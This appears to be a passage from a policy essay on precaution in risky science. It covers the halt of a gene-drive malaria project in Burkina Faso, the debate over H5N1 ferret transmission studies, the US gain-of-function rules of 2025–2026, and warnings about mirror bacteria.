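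The reasons for the shutdown are hard to establish. The ministry's press release gave none, according to Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*. According to an abstract of Kupferschmidt's report, the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* (2026) lists biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. The concern about sovereignty fits the campaign that preceded the shutdown. Activists had described the project as a danger to the country's "health sovereignty", according to Adegoke (2025), in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub*.

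Some of the opposition rested on falsehoods, such as the claim that the mosquitoes were weapons meant to spread disease or sterilise people. In a part of Kupferschmidt's report reproduced by the blog jmason.ie (2025), Mark Duerksen, of a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense, says such campaigns in the region are often linked to Russian networks. But other critics made arguments that deserve an answer. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) quotes the objections of a Burkinabe coalition, CVAB, that gene drive could wipe out a species, that its effects are unknown and might be irreversible, and that safer alternatives exist. In its introduction to CVAB's (2025) statement welcoming the halt, the African Centre for Biodiversity alleged that the project had obtained consent through intimidation and false promises.

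Target Malaria replied that it had complied with national law since 2012 and that it respected the decision. In a later statement, it also pointed to the harm malaria does in Burkina Faso, which had an estimated 8.1 million cases and more than 16,000 deaths in 2023, in a population of 23.5 million.

The halt is hard to defend as a proportionate response to the August release. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, and the authorities had approved them a month earlier. If the ministry wanted to keep gene drives out of the country, it could have refused permission when the project reached that stage. If it doubted the villagers' consent, it could have suspended the releases while someone independent investigated. It does not seem to have said what evidence would let the project resume, so the halt worked as a ban and obliged no one to reduce the uncertainty. Spraying the village also cut short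 the study of the released insects, after the team had taken whatever risk the release involved.

CVAB could reply that the first releases are a slippery slope toward a gene drive. That argument has some force, because the consortium openly describes those releases as preparation. But it is a much better reason for an early public decision on whether the country would ever accept a gene drive than for police sealing a laboratory a week after a lawful release.

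Nakkazi (2025) reported in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* that the suspension in Burkina Faso had also upset the plans of scientists in Uganda who work on their own modified mosquitoes. Uganda is still studying the male-bias strain in containment but has no environmental release planned, according to Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos*.

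### The IUCN votes

Two months after the halt, conservationists had a similar argument at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) in Abu Dhabi, over Motion 133, which called for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. IUCN's members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. The draft sent to the plenary, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), offered "precautionary deferment" as an alternative to "moratorium" in the title. The motion failed by a single vote, according to Beyond GM (2025), which opposed the outcome.

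IUCN members did adopt Motion 087, a policy on synthetic biology and nature conservation, on 14 October 2025 (IUCN, *6th Sitting vote results*, 2025). Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025), a supporter's account, reports that 88% of votes were in favour. The policy covers medical uses that could affect nature (IUCN, 2025), so it is relevant to malaria mosquitoes. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that observers took the two votes as support for judging each case separately.

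Supporters of gene drive research welcomed the result, but if both vote counts are right, they only narrowly avoided a moratorium. So few members opposed the policy and so many backed the moratorium that a good number probably supported both, which would be consistent for anyone who wants rules for laboratory research and no releases yet.

### When the last stage cannot be reversed

In the early stages of a gene drive programme, researchers can learn how long modified males survive outdoors, how far they fly and whether wild females mate with them. Cage experiments can show whether a drive spreads and whether resistance to it appears. The authorities also get practice monitoring a release, and villagers can see whether the team keeps its promises.

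The earlier stages do not reproduce the last one, the release of gene-drive mosquitoes, on a smaller scale. Sterile males die out regardless of how many are released, whereas a successful drive spreads by itself from a small number of mosquitoes. Cage trials also leave out predators, competing species and national borders. *Think Global Health* raises the possibility that modified mosquitoes will enter countries that never consented, and the question of what happens if the target species turns out to carry other diseases too. A remote island would be safer for a first release, but more isolated sites resemble the mainland less.

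This undermines the main reason for testing before a decision. In the earlier example, a perfect test raised the value of the decision from 1.2 to 9.2 because a ban was still possible after a bad result. If the test is itself an irreversible release, a ban comes too late and the value stays at 1.2. Earlier stages can still help by changing the estimated chance of danger. If good results in cages and with non-drive mosquitoes halved it from 8% to 4%, the release would be worth 5.6, but the regulator would still have to make the final decision on that indirect evidence.

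The step-by-step rule does not resolve this problem. Read strictly, recital 25 requires field tests in the ecosystems that a GMO could affect, but a field test of a working gene drive may already be the full release. European law does not govern releases in Africa, but any staged programme would face the same difficulty. Before the first open trial, a regulator could ask developers for a drive designed to die out or a proven way to reverse one. Without either, the regulator should judge the trial by the standard for permanent deployment, and neighbouring countries would have a strong claim to take part in the decision.

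Refusing to release gene-drive mosquitoes also carries risks. UA.News reports 610,000 malaria deaths worldwide in 2024, most of them in Africa, and Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials of a gene drive by 2030. Ali Tapsoba of CVAB wants a moratorium because losing the mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects on the environment. A health ministry weighing that uncertainty against the deaths needs to know how much protection a drive would add to bed nets, drugs and vaccines. Cage experiments give only a rough idea, because several mosquito species carry malaria in Africa and a drive aimed at one may achieve little where others do most of the biting.

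## Pathogens made more dangerous in the laboratory

Researchers would release a gene drive on purpose and might then be unable to recall it. A flu virus altered to spread between people would be just as hard to recall, but researchers intend to keep it in a sealed laboratory. The case for the research therefore depends on how often containment fails and on what researchers can learn from it.

### The ferret studies

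H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people, mostly those who handle poultry. By the end of 2011 the World Health Organization had counted nearly 600 human cases since 2003, and almost 60% of those patients had died. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. The virus had hardly ever passed from one person to another, and virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so easily. Governments were preparing for an H5N1 pandemic, which could not happen unless the virus evolved this ability.

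Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tried to find out whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread among people. They used ferrets, which catch and pass on human flu much as people do. NIH funded both teams. In 2011 each reported that it had made a version of the virus that could travel between ferrets through the air, so the fact that the virus had not yet spread among people did not prove that it never would.

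The results alarmed people because the altered viruses might infect a laboratory worker and spread from there, and because the papers might help someone else make them. Neither team's virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air, but nobody knew what either would do in people. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It dropped the request the following March, after the researchers had revised their papers, although its members were divided over Fouchier's paper. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could publish.

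Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, who ran the parts of NIH that had paid for the work, defended it in a newspaper article with Gary Nabel, "A flu risk worth taking". They thought a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory, and that the research would help people prepare for it. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this research, objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. His essay is hostile throughout, but he is right that the first large official assessment came years after the experiments.

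### Two pauses

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would stop this work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government issued new rules the month after it ended. Under the rules for H5N1, the Department of Health and Human Services would fund an experiment like the ferret studies only if it addressed an important public health question that no safer method could answer. This is proportionality's necessity test, applied to the experiment instead of the restriction.

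Like the halt of 1974, this one was voluntary and narrow. The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, but they showed that good laboratories make elementary mistakes. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

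Collins told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later made exceptions for ten of them. So many exceptions suggest that the original wording covered a good deal of work that officials did not think especially dangerous.

### The dispute over numbers

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, tried to estimate the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They began with American records of high-containment laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. From models of how flu spreads, they took the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic to be between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives

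0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

as the yearly chance that one laboratory doing this work causes a pandemic.

They put the expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from not knowing how deadly the virus would be. If a pandemic infected a third of the world's seven billion people and killed 1% of those infected, about 23 million would die, so a 0.01% chance of it amounts to roughly 2,000 expected deaths. If it killed 60% of those infected, the share of known H5N1 patients who had died, the toll would be 1.4 billion, and a 0.1% chance of that amounts to 1.4 million expected deaths.

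Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) with a figure millions of times lower. He estimated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

The two sides disagreed about which accidents to count. The infections in the American records came from bacteria and a fungus, and Fouchier thought laboratories working with viruses had a better record. He also argued that an average over many laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own, which had been designed for this research. His staff wore respirators, worked with animals in sealed cabinets, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would get antiviral drugs and go into isolation after an accident. He lowered his estimate of the risk further for each group of safeguards.

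Most of the gap comes from those reductions. Six safeguards that each stop nine failures in ten will reduce a risk a millionfold, but only if they fail independently, and they often fail together. A worker who does not notice a leaking respirator will not report it, so nobody gives the worker drugs or orders isolation. Viruses have also escaped from well-equipped laboratories. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and in Beijing it spread to other people, one of whom died.

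Fouchier's estimate is too low to be credible, even if his laboratory was excellent. If there is even one chance in a million that his assumptions are badly wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is correct, that alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 10 billion, three times his entire figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby may well have overstated the danger for a laboratory like his, since their average includes less careful laboratories and different microbes. But an estimate a hundred times lower than theirs would still be much closer to theirs than to Fouchier's.

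Whether the research is worth doing depends largely on which of these figures one accepts. Suppose that natural flu pandemics kill an average of 300,000 people a year, counting the years without one. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, one laboratory would have to prevent about 0.7% of those deaths to offset its own risk, which would be difficult but conceivable for a single research programme. At the high end, the research would do more harm than good even if it ended natural flu pandemics. On Fouchier's figure, the expected loss is about 0.04 deaths a year even for the deadliest virus, so almost any benefit would justify the research.

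### Safer ways to the same answer

During the funding pause, NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) didn't settle the dispute over numbers, because Gryphon's analysts found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to estimate how often an accident would cause a pandemic. They instead estimated how much worse an accident with an altered strain would be than the same accident with a natural one. The difference was small for many experiments and large for a few. The government's advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

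The analysts assessed the benefits separately from the risks and left it to others to weigh them against each other. They found that other methods could provide some of the benefits researchers claimed, but that using an altered strain was the only or quickest way to get other benefits.

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argue that safer research would do more for public health than these experiments. Researchers can compare samples from human and animal outbreaks, build computer models, or study single viral proteins, which cannot infect anyone. They can also work on vaccines that protect against many strains, which would be useful whichever virus came next. Lipsitch and Galvani also calculate the risk of a modest programme of experiments with novel pathogens. If ten laboratories each work for ten years with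 a 0.2% yearly chance of an accidental infection, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

Defenders of the ferret studies reply that these methods examine only parts of the problem. A protein's behavior in a dish may suggest that a virus can spread, they argue, but only tests of the whole virus in living animals show whether it does. This is a good argument for the original experiments, because some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals. It is a weaker argument for later experiments, because a second demonstration that this can happen adds much less.

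The ferret studies were supposed to provide earlier warning, and public health agencies do now check H5N1 samples for mutations that the studies pointed to. Critics answer that the same mutation can have different effects in different strains, so these checks can raise false alarms and miss dangerous samples. The list of mutations may also make no difference to policy, since a health ministry might cull infected poultry and stockpile vaccine without it. Anyone proposing such an experiment should therefore be able to name the decision it could change, and so should developers who train harmful AI models in order to study them.

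### What the ethicists proposed

Frida Kuhlau, a Swedish bioethicist, and colleagues asked in *A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2011) whether precaution suits research that others could misuse. They wrote before the ferret controversy and were thinking mainly of biological weapons. They divide the principle into four elements: a threat, uncertainty about it, an action, and a prescription, which sets how binding the action is. They argue that scientists have a duty to take precautions when there is serious and credible concern that legitimate research could threaten health or security.

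This version is closer to Rio than to Wingspread because it does not require scientists to prove an experiment safe. Environmental precaution mostly governs how governments deal with other people's activities, whereas Kuhlau and colleagues put the duty on the researchers themselves and want policy-makers to share the work of finding out about possible harms. They accept that the principle is too general to apply without judgment and recommend using it flexibly. It would have required Fouchier and Kawaoka to take the dangers seriously before starting their experiments, but would not have settled whether they should go ahead.

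Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University, is more specific. NIH commissioned his *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) alongside the Gryphon assessment. He proposes eight principles and treats each as a matter of degree, so that an experiment becomes more acceptable the better it meets them:

- The research addresses an important public health problem.
- There is good reason to expect an answer, and benefits that outweigh the risks. Selgelid calls this proportionality.
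- No less risky study would give a similarly useful answer, and the researchers have reduced the remaining risks as far as they reasonably can.
- People could control the consequences if something went wrong.
- Risks and benefits fall fairly on different groups, and anyone harmed receives compensation.
- The decision comes from a legitimate process that reflects the values of the public.
- Decisions rest on evidence, and someone gathers more where it is lacking.
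- Other countries are consulted, because a pandemic would reach them too.

Under Selgelid's version of proportionality, the scientist has to show that the experiment is worth the risk and that no safer one would do, whereas the legal test puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict the research. Both tests are reasonable, but when nobody can estimate the risk, a restriction may fail the legal test for lack of support while the experiment itself fails Selgelid's for the same reason. His allocation of the burden seems right for the few experiments that could start a pandemic, since an accident could kill people all over the world who never agreed to the research, but it would be excessive for ordinary virology.

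The main difficulty in using Selgelid's principles is that they set no cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable research. A study might address a vital problem and have no safer alternative, yet use a virus that nobody could contain after an escape. Selgelid would call it less acceptable than a study with a containable virus, but a funding agency has to decide whether to fund it.

### From case-by-case review to a second halt

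The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review. Funding agencies had to send an HHS panel any proposal they expected to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The panel considered whether a safer method would work equally well and whether the benefits justified the risks. As written, the policy was close to what Selgelid had recommended.

The panel's weak point was that it could review only what the agencies referred to it, and those agencies had usually already decided that they liked the science. It saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). Perhaps few proposals were dangerous enough to qualify for review, but nobody outside the agencies could check.

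A May 2024 policy subjected more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for being clearer than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Funding agencies still decided which experiments got the stricter review, as Reason points out. Critics of the policy wanted a reviewer outside the department that pays for the research. In March 2025, members of Congress introduced bills to create one, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. A February 2025 bill would instead have cut off federal grants to institutions that do this kind of work.

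The Trump administration suspended the 2024 policy before it took effect. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write new rules. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies. By July NIH had suspended dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that some of the suspended work was essential to public health. The new rules were due in early September 2025 and came more than ten months late.

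### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2017 review, the 2024 policy and two older policies. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

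An experiment falls under the prohibition if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, or bringing back an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. The experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for example an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Federal agencies may not fund such work at home or abroad. The policy also restricts research in foreign countries, mainly because of national security concerns and weak local oversight.

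Research goes into a "potential" category if it "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an independent review body confirms that it isn't in the prohibited category.

The line between the two categories is unclear. An outcome is "potential" if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and the government does not define the "substantial risk" that makes research prohibited. If experts gave an experiment a one in ten chance of making a virus more transmissible, the experiment could fall into either category. The definition also covers work that *achieves* one of the outcomes, so an experiment can become prohibited when it unexpectedly produces one. The lead scientist must then stop the work at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. This is a sensible safety rule, though risk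 research is also meant to find unexpected dangers of this kind.

The government is inconsistent about whether benefits matter. The policy begins by saying that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition says that some research will contribute to vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. On one reading, officials have already weighed the benefits for the whole category, so an applicant cannot argue that they justify a particular experiment. On the other, the weighing is part of deciding whether an experiment belongs in the category, so a sufficiently valuable one would not be banned. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency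 preparedness, favours the second reading because it describes the prohibited work as carrying the highest risks "without commensurate benefits".

This difference matters for proportionality. If benefits count, the prohibition is a balancing test with a strong presumption against the research. Otherwise, it works like a zero-risk policy, under which a ban is always the least restrictive means. A scientist would be unwise to assume that benefits count, because each applicant must attest in writing which category the work is in, and the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. Either can lose up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences for a violation.

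### What falls outside the ban

The White House's high-risk life sciences policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. In the meantime, a group of officials will monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

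This exclusion makes sense if the worry is an accident, since a computer file cannot infect anyone. It also leaves researchers a safer way to study some of the same questions, as Lipsitch and Galvani wanted. The exclusion makes less sense for information hazards. The government counts these among the "significant negative societal consequences" that can make laboratory work prohibited, but a dangerous design is just as useful to an attacker if its author never built it. A ban on computational biology would be far too broad, but monitoring is a weak safeguard for the few projects whose results nobody should publish.

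The ban covers only federally funded research. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must also look for dangerous work with other funding and report it every year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them might count against it if it later applies for federal funding. The NIH guidelines of 1976 had the same gap. The government says in a footnote that stopping all such research would require legislation, and it has asked a group of officials to study the options.

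The danger of an accident does not depend on who funded the experiment. Restricting only federally funded research is therefore hard to justify by the size of the risk, and the restriction's scope reflects what a president can do without Congress. It could increase the risk if some of the work moved to private or foreign laboratories with less oversight. It is unclear how much would move, because most basic virology has little commercial value and depends on public grants.

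### Waiting for the review body

The "potential" category is meant to work as a licensing system. A scientist submits a plan for reducing the risks, the review body gives its opinion, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. The process depends on the review body, which the government did not have when it issued the policy.

The May 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, confirms that every project NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remains paused. The policy gives agencies until 18 October (90 days) to set up the body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to institutions. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at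 the University of Minnesota, also gives mid-November as the expected time of implementation. As of early October 2026, there is no public sign that the body is working.

Researchers whose projects are allowed subject to review cannot currently get that review, so the licensing requirement works as a moratorium. Each institution must set up its own review committee and procedures before it can send a "potential" proposal to an agency, and it has until 16 January 2027 to do so. If an institution takes all that time, the answer could come as late as mid-April even if officials meet their 90-day deadline, almost two years after the suspension began. Proposals involving emergencies or national security can be reviewed in 30 days or less, but they go through the same body.

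A short delay to build a review system is easy to defend, but a delay this long is not, because scientists can do nothing to end it. Even a laboratory that proved its experiment harmless would still have to wait for officials to appoint a committee, whereas in 1974 researchers could work on the conditions for ending the halt. The government could have kept the HHS panel running for paused projects until the new body was ready, which would have protected the public about as well with much less disruption to research. Officials who distrusted the panel could have appointed a few outside experts to decide urgent cases.

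### Supporters and critics

In its announcement, HHS argues that the old oversight was weak and that rules should depend on what an experiment could cause, and no longer on whether its pathogen is on a list. Bhattacharya argued for a categorical ban in the Wall Street Journal, writing that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue" (as reported by Nextgov). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the prohibition because it would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also approves of the case-by-case treatment of the grey zone, since no list can anticipate everything biologists will try.

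ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, the line between its two categories is ambiguous and its penalties are high. It expects the policy to stop research that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". This is Sunstein's argument that precaution creates its own risks, which applies more strongly to broad bans than to narrow ones.

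Both sides are partly right. Lists do leave gaps, and an American policy of 2012 covered only 15 agents and toxins, so it missed any virus not yet discovered. But with a definition this open, a cautious scientist will avoid any experiment that comes close to meeting it. A scientist who wrongly declares an experiment harmless can lose five years of funding, and one who declares it "potential" currently faces an indefinite wait. Some will choose another subject. The policy's burden includes all the harmless research that people drop for this reason, which nobody will be able to count. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks this deterrent effect is intentional. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, told Reardon that the policy could turn out anywhere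 "from too permissive to too restrictive".

The new review body improves on the old panel in one respect. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, a consultant in infection prevention, who asks what gap another committee would fill. The old panel depended entirely on others to refer applications to it, whereas the new body may also audit up to a quarter of those that scientists have declared harmless. It must also publish a yearly report. It is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision, and officials sit on it.

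Clearer criteria would help more than another reorganisation. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt and publish objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. These criteria belong in the guidance due in November, which could specify how likely an outcome must be to count as a "substantial risk" and whether an applicant may rely on the footnote about benefits.

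### How British funders do it

Britain's main public funders of biology and medicine, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council and the Medical Research Council, have had a joint policy with the Wellcome Trust, a large charity, on the misuse of research since 2005. Applicants have to consider on the form whether others could misuse their research, the funders ask reviewers to raise concerns, and the funding committee weighs the risks and benefits of each proposal. The funders do not prohibit any category of experiment.

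British law regulates laboratory safety separately. Anyone who wants to do high-risk work with genetically modified microbes needs consent from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, regardless of who funds the work. British rules restrict which questions scientists may study less than American rules do, but they cover a wider range of laboratories, which is a better arrangement for preventing accidents.

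The British approach has the same weakness as the American review of 2017, since it relies on applicants to notice dangers in their own work and on funders to reject science they admire. A safety regulator only partly makes up for this, because it mainly checks containment, which does not prevent dangerous findings from being published. A British committee could also approve an experiment with a small chance of starting a pandemic, and people in other countries would have no say. But a scientist can get a decision on a borderline proposal and, if it is refused, can get the reasons and submit a safer design.

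## Mirror bacteria and the study of a risk without the organism

Mirror bacteria do not exist and could not evolve from existing life, so if one ever appears, somebody will almost certainly have built it. Supporters of the ferret studies could argue that an airborne H5N1 might evolve in nature whether or not anyone studied it, but that argument does not apply to mirror bacteria.

Many molecules have two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use only one form. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. The cell should work as well as an ordinary one because its parts would still fit each other, but many of them would not fit the molecules of other organisms. Evolution cannot produce such a cell because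 it proceeds in small steps, and all of these molecules would have to be reversed at once.

Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University, writes that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components, and no laboratory has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Researchers estimate that creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The US National Science Foundation funded early work in 2019, awarding two grants together worth nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports.

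### The warning of December 2024

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create these organisms. The 38 scientists were summarising a 299-page technical report, released at the same time, that many of them had helped write. Most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger. Katarzyna Adamala had worked toward mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The scientists at Asilomar had approved work they wanted to do, whereas some of these authors were arguing against their own work. That makes their warning more credible, though not necessarily correct.

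Their main fear is that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In people and other vertebrates, part of the immune response depends on cutting foreign proteins into pieces and displaying the pieces to immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body clears them. If the body failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. They might not need the adaptations that restrict most germs to a few hosts, so the same bacterium could infect people, animals and plants.

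Adamala and colleagues also expect mirror bacteria to have few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would be worse at feeding, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the authors think there are enough of these for common bacteria to grow. The authors "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

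The safeguards used for recombinant DNA do not reassure them. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient not found in nature, much as NIH required weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. But the bacterium might evolve out of that dependence, and others could repeat the work without the safeguard. New drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Even releasing mirror viruses to hunt the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm, according to the technical report, as quoted by the journalist Hanks in The Debrief.

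### Research without the organism

Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They say that research aimed at creating them should not be permitted and that funders should say they won't pay for it. They would also bar anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and they suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of some raw materials. They want no new restrictions on single mirror molecules for drugs and research, and they want most work on synthetic cells to continue.

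They are also willing to see research on the danger itself, as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors along the way. They mention three kinds:

- Studies of how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.
- Methods for detecting mirror bacteria, and surveillance systems that would use them.
- Work on countermeasures, in an open and international setting so that countries can trust each other's motives.

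Computer models are another substitute. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, thinks scientists should next check whether immune systems really would fail to detect the bacteria. He believes an ordinary laboratory could do this.

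Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* that many of the gaps in knowledge about mirror life are the technical barriers that stop anyone from building it. A government that funded research to fill them all would help create the hazard it wanted to understand. Their framework therefore separates questions that help people prepare from questions whose answers would make construction easier. A grant applicant could describe either kind as "reducing uncertainty", so a funder has to look at what each result could be used for.

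If immune cells ignore mirror molecules, the case against the organism gets stronger. A vigorous response is only partly reassuring, because a living bacterium, unlike a purified protein, multiplies and moves through the body. Fady and colleagues therefore worry that research on such substitutes could create a false sense of security. The polyoma team avoided this problem because it could test the actual bacteria in mice, but AI researchers face it when they study small, deliberately harmful models as stand-ins for more capable ones.

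### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is indirect, and the people who issued the warning admit it. Michael Kay, a biochemist who helped write it, said that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk, according to IFLScience. Zhu points out that a bacterium also contains glycans, complex sugars whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA. Immune systems might therefore respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to mirror proteins alone. British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news.

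These are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions. To cause a global catastrophe, the bacterium would have to find enough food, survive outdoors, spread, and overcome the defences of many species. Evidence against any one of these steps would lower the estimated risk considerably. Several of the questions are ecological, and experiments on single molecules won't answer them.

But precaution does not require proof, and Adamala and colleagues offer much more than the bare suspicion that the European Commission rules out as grounds for precaution. They give a mechanism for each step and laboratory evidence for part of the immune argument. That seems enough to justify a restriction that would stop little useful work, but not one that would stop a great deal, so the dispute is mostly about how much a restriction would stop.

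### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

Zhu agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but he worries about restrictions on the research that would precede them. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke a milder immune response, so companies and universities are developing dozens of them as possible drugs. Mirror enzymes might one day break down plastic waste. He compares early limits on this research to banning alternating current before cities were electrified, or molecular cloning long before anyone used it to make insulin. He argues that if a danger this distant justified a moratorium, so would all sorts of dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science.

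Zhu's comparison with cloning only weakly supports his objection. The 1974 halt was narrow. It came before anyone had made insulin through cloning, and it did not stop scientists from doing so later. The 2024 proposal is also narrow, and it exempts the molecules that Zhu wants to turn into drugs. His objection is stronger against limits on the mirror ribosome.

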